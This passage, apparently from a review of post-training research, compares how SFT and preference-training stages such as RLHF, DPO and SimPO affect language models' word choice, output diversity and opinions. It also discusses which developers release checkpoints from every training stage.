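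Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer these words. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. After they excluded careless raters, the remaining participants chose the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference. Labellers could therefore have taught Llama these words. Checking whether they did requires knowing how often the model used the words just before preference training, and Meta has not released that version. Juzek and Ward name OLMo, which has an SFT checkpoint, as a strong option for such work now.

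### An effect of RLHF in a model without RLHF

An early case shows how wrong this kind of inference can go. In November 2022 the research company Conjecture published "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", a post since renamed *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Mode collapse means that a model keeps giving one or a few answers when many would be acceptable. The post studied text-davinci-002, a public OpenAI model that strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random whole number up to 100.

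The author then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. In the discussion under the correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a reader passed on OpenAI's description of the training as SFT on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had given the top mark. The author had talked about the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected.

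Conjecture's later post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compared an OpenAI base model with text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. When asked for a random number, text-davinci-003 did not settle on 97, and across four prompts the base model's entropy was not consistently the highest. Mode collapse seemed more pronounced in text-davinci-002.

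That result was also inconclusive. Readers objected that the entropy of a single next token misses repetition across whole poems or stories, and one found text-davinci-003's poems much more repetitive than the other model's. In addition, the highly rated outputs in the supervised data came from earlier trained models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, SFT may have reproduced a tendency that RLHF created.

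### Diversity, one stage at a time

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained the intermediate supervised model themselves. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then ran PPO from this supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which was also the reference model. In a third condition, they left the SFT model's weights unchanged and used the reward model to select the best of 16 summaries.

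GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. RLHF beat SFT both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were absent from the fine-tuning data. All three methods lost about as much performance from Reddit to news, so on this task preference training improved the summaries without making the skill transfer better. The team also tested released SFT and RLHF models on instruction following, where RLHF generalised clearly better on the hardest shift, to instructions with several steps. The abstract's general claim that RLHF generalises better rests largely on that test.

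To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike than SFT summaries, both in wording and in meaning. A third measure, based on whether the summaries contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference. Across different posts, RLHF reduced variety only slightly. Best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model without losing variety in wording or meaning, so the reward model alone cannot explain the loss under RLHF.

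The base model, supervised data and starting weights were the same, so the narrowing came from preference training, which supports part of what Mohammadi suspected. However, in initial tests on the instruction-following models, which are closer to a chat assistant, the team found no meaningful difference in diversity, perhaps because its measures suit short texts. The diversity comparison also leaves out the base model, so SFT may already have removed more variety than RLHF did.

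A heavier KL penalty lowered both the quality of the summaries and the variety among summaries of the same post. In theory, it should have kept the model closer to the SFT model, which was more varied. Conjecture had used the same reasoning to argue that RLHF need not cause more collapse than SFT.

The training data also affects which stage narrows a model most. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows three lineages of Olmo 3, all with the same base. Diversity fell most sharply during SFT when two teacher models supplied the supervised data, but during DPO when the sources were more varied. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty then slightly reversed the narrowing from DPO. Comparing the SFT and final models would therefore understate DPO's effect on diversity.

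Lower diversity is not always a loss, since on some tasks nearly all the narrowing came from removing wrong answers. On others, the correct answers became more alike. Entropy alone does not distinguish these cases. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that SFT and reward-based training affect the spread of next-token probabilities and the variety of finished outputs differently, so the choice of measure can also change which stage appears responsible for the lower diversity.

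### Opinions, one stage at a time

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, applied the same idea to opinions. They took Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained each on one of two supervised datasets, then with PPO, DPO or SimPO. At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o classified whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

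For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Preference training on UltraFeedback then lowered it. The table of these later changes does not name its model, but the discussion around it concerns this one:

| Method after SFT | Change during SFT | Change during preference training | Total |
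|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.38 | −0.10 | +0.28 |
| DPO | +0.38 | −0.12 | +0.26 |
| SimPO | +0.38 | −0.17 | +0.21 |

If the figures do belong together, comparing only the base and final models would show a rise of 0.21 to 0.28 in neutral answers. Attributing that rise to preference training would be wrong, because preference training reduced neutral answers, reversing between a quarter and almost half of the increase from SFT.

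Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT sets a model's values and that standard preference training changes them little or not at all. The first claim is well supported. SFT used about four times as many examples as preference training, but most of the immigration shift occurred within the first 9% of its steps, so the larger dataset does not explain SFT's larger effect. The claim about preference training is too strong, because SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, more than the 0.15 rise in support on immigration from SFT on Alpaca, the other dataset.

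The weak effect also comes more from the data than from the methods. In UltraFeedback, the preferred and rejected responses usually express similar values and differ in style. When the team generated 9,453 pairs of responses that took opposite sides and marked the supportive side as preferred, DPO shifted support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO did not change it.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports an internal test that agrees with the first half of this conclusion. The team fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Google's usual supervised data. The resulting models behaved much like the production models on tests of refusals, unsafe answers, moral dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks. The result surprised the team, who do not claim that it holds for other model families. Outsiders cannot repeat the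 test because Google has released neither the pretrained models nor the SFT versions.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, showed that the effect of one training stage depends on the stages around it. They trained three base models on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers, and varied the share of training answers from the first group from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Among the model answers that matched either group, they measured the share that matched the first.

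On topics covered in training, models generally sided with the larger group more often than its share of the data. When every stage before the last used balanced data, training with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least. Running GRPO before DPO produced some of the strongest exaggeration. A released model was trained in only one order, so the effect measured for a stage may not hold in a different order.

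The team also made eleven SFT versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with scores from 0.00 to 0.99. Further SFT on a roughly balanced mix brought every version back to equal agreement with both groups, while DPO on balanced data left each close to its starting score. Preference training therefore doesn't account for a fixed share of a model's opinions, so an estimate from one release can't be applied to another. The experiment also doesn't show how much each training stage changed any released model, because its data consists of survey answers chosen for the purpose.

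Liu and colleagues also had opinionated models answer ordinary questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models took on some of the teachers' opinions in every case. Supervised data from a preference-trained model can therefore carry that model's preferences, which complicates even a perfectly matched comparison. For example, Bhatia and colleagues think training on WildChat led models to answer neutrally because GPT-3.5 tends to give neutral answers. Stage-by-stage measurement correctly places that change in SFT, but GPT-3.5's neutrality may have come from OpenAI's preference training.

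### Developers that release every stage

For a few model families, anyone can now run such a comparison without training a substitute. The main ones come from the Allen Institute for AI:

| Family | Published weights |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3, built on Meta's Llama 3 base models | SFT, DPO and final models |
| OLMo 2 | Base, SFT, DPO and final models |
| Olmo 3 | Base model and several post-training lineages, with SFT and DPO checkpoints |
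| Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Mistral-7B | Base and finished models |

The last row covers the model families used in most of the experiments on the Base and Instruct setups. Their developers published no model between the base and instruct versions.

When a release includes a checkpoint from each training stage, the easiest study is to run the same test on all of them. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) does this with the four models of OLMo-2-7B to find at which stage diversity falls. The base model receives plain prompts and the other three use their chat templates, so comparing base with SFT mixes the effect of training with a change of format. Comparing SFT with DPO avoids this problem and isolates preference training.

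A released SFT model can also be the starting point for new training. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, asked whether preference pairs can improve a model when both responses come from weak models. In the official Tülu 3 data, large models wrote the responses and GPT-4o graded them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT model but took every preferred response from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected one from its 1.5-billion-parameter sibling. No judge graded the pairs. These are average scores over 11 benchmarks:

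| Starting model | Before DPO | DPO on the official pairs | DPO on the weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 57.2 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 50.0 | 54.8 | 55.0 |

For each model, one released checkpoint is the starting model, the reference and the baseline, and the developer's DPO model, trained from the same checkpoint, is a second comparison. Preference training on the weak pairs added 6.2 points for Tülu and 5.0 for OLMo. Those scores are 0.4 and 0.2 points higher than training on the official pairs gave. These differences are too small to matter, but the claim is only that the weak pairs do as well as the official ones.

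The study also controls for the extra text. Training Tülu further with SFT on one Qwen model's responses, which amounts to Preferred-FT, helped only when that Qwen model was stronger than Tülu. DPO helped even when the preferred responses came from a weaker model, so the contrast with the rejected responses must have contributed. Tülu had already learned from stronger models during its own SFT, as Geng and colleagues point out, so further SFT may have had less to add.

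The same paper also reports an experiment of the older kind, which starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and uses weak pairs filtered from UltraFeedback. DPO raised the average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the preferred responses lowered it to 56.1. This 0.6-point gain from DPO is not directly comparable to the 6.2-point gain in the Tülu experiment, which used different pairs and benchmarks. But someone with only the instruct model would have seen a barely measurable benefit from DPO.

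### What a staged release cannot match

Staged releases cover few base models, so researchers who want to test whether a result holds for Qwen or Gemma still have to train the SFT model themselves, as Bhatia et al. and Liu et al. did for Qwen. This is often feasible, since Gorbatovski et al. got a usable starting model from about 20,000 conversations. Training the SFT model this way gives a matched chain, but not the one that produced the developer's instruct model.

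The developer has also fixed the data and the order of the stages. The Tülu checkpoints show what DPO added after one supervised mixture, but not what it would have added after a narrower one, and the Olmo 3 lineages suggest that the effect could be quite different. The SFT checkpoint may be weaker than the best possible supervised model, since the developer made it as a step toward DPO. A staged release also usually includes only one run of each stage, so researchers cannot tell from it how much the difference between two checkpoints would vary if the developer trained them again.

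The two families in the weak-pair experiment are not fully independent, because the Allen Institute built the OLMo 2 preference data in nearly the same way as the Tülu 3 data. The second result shows that the finding holds with a different base model, but a chain from another developer, with a different supervised mixture and different prompts, would be a harder test.
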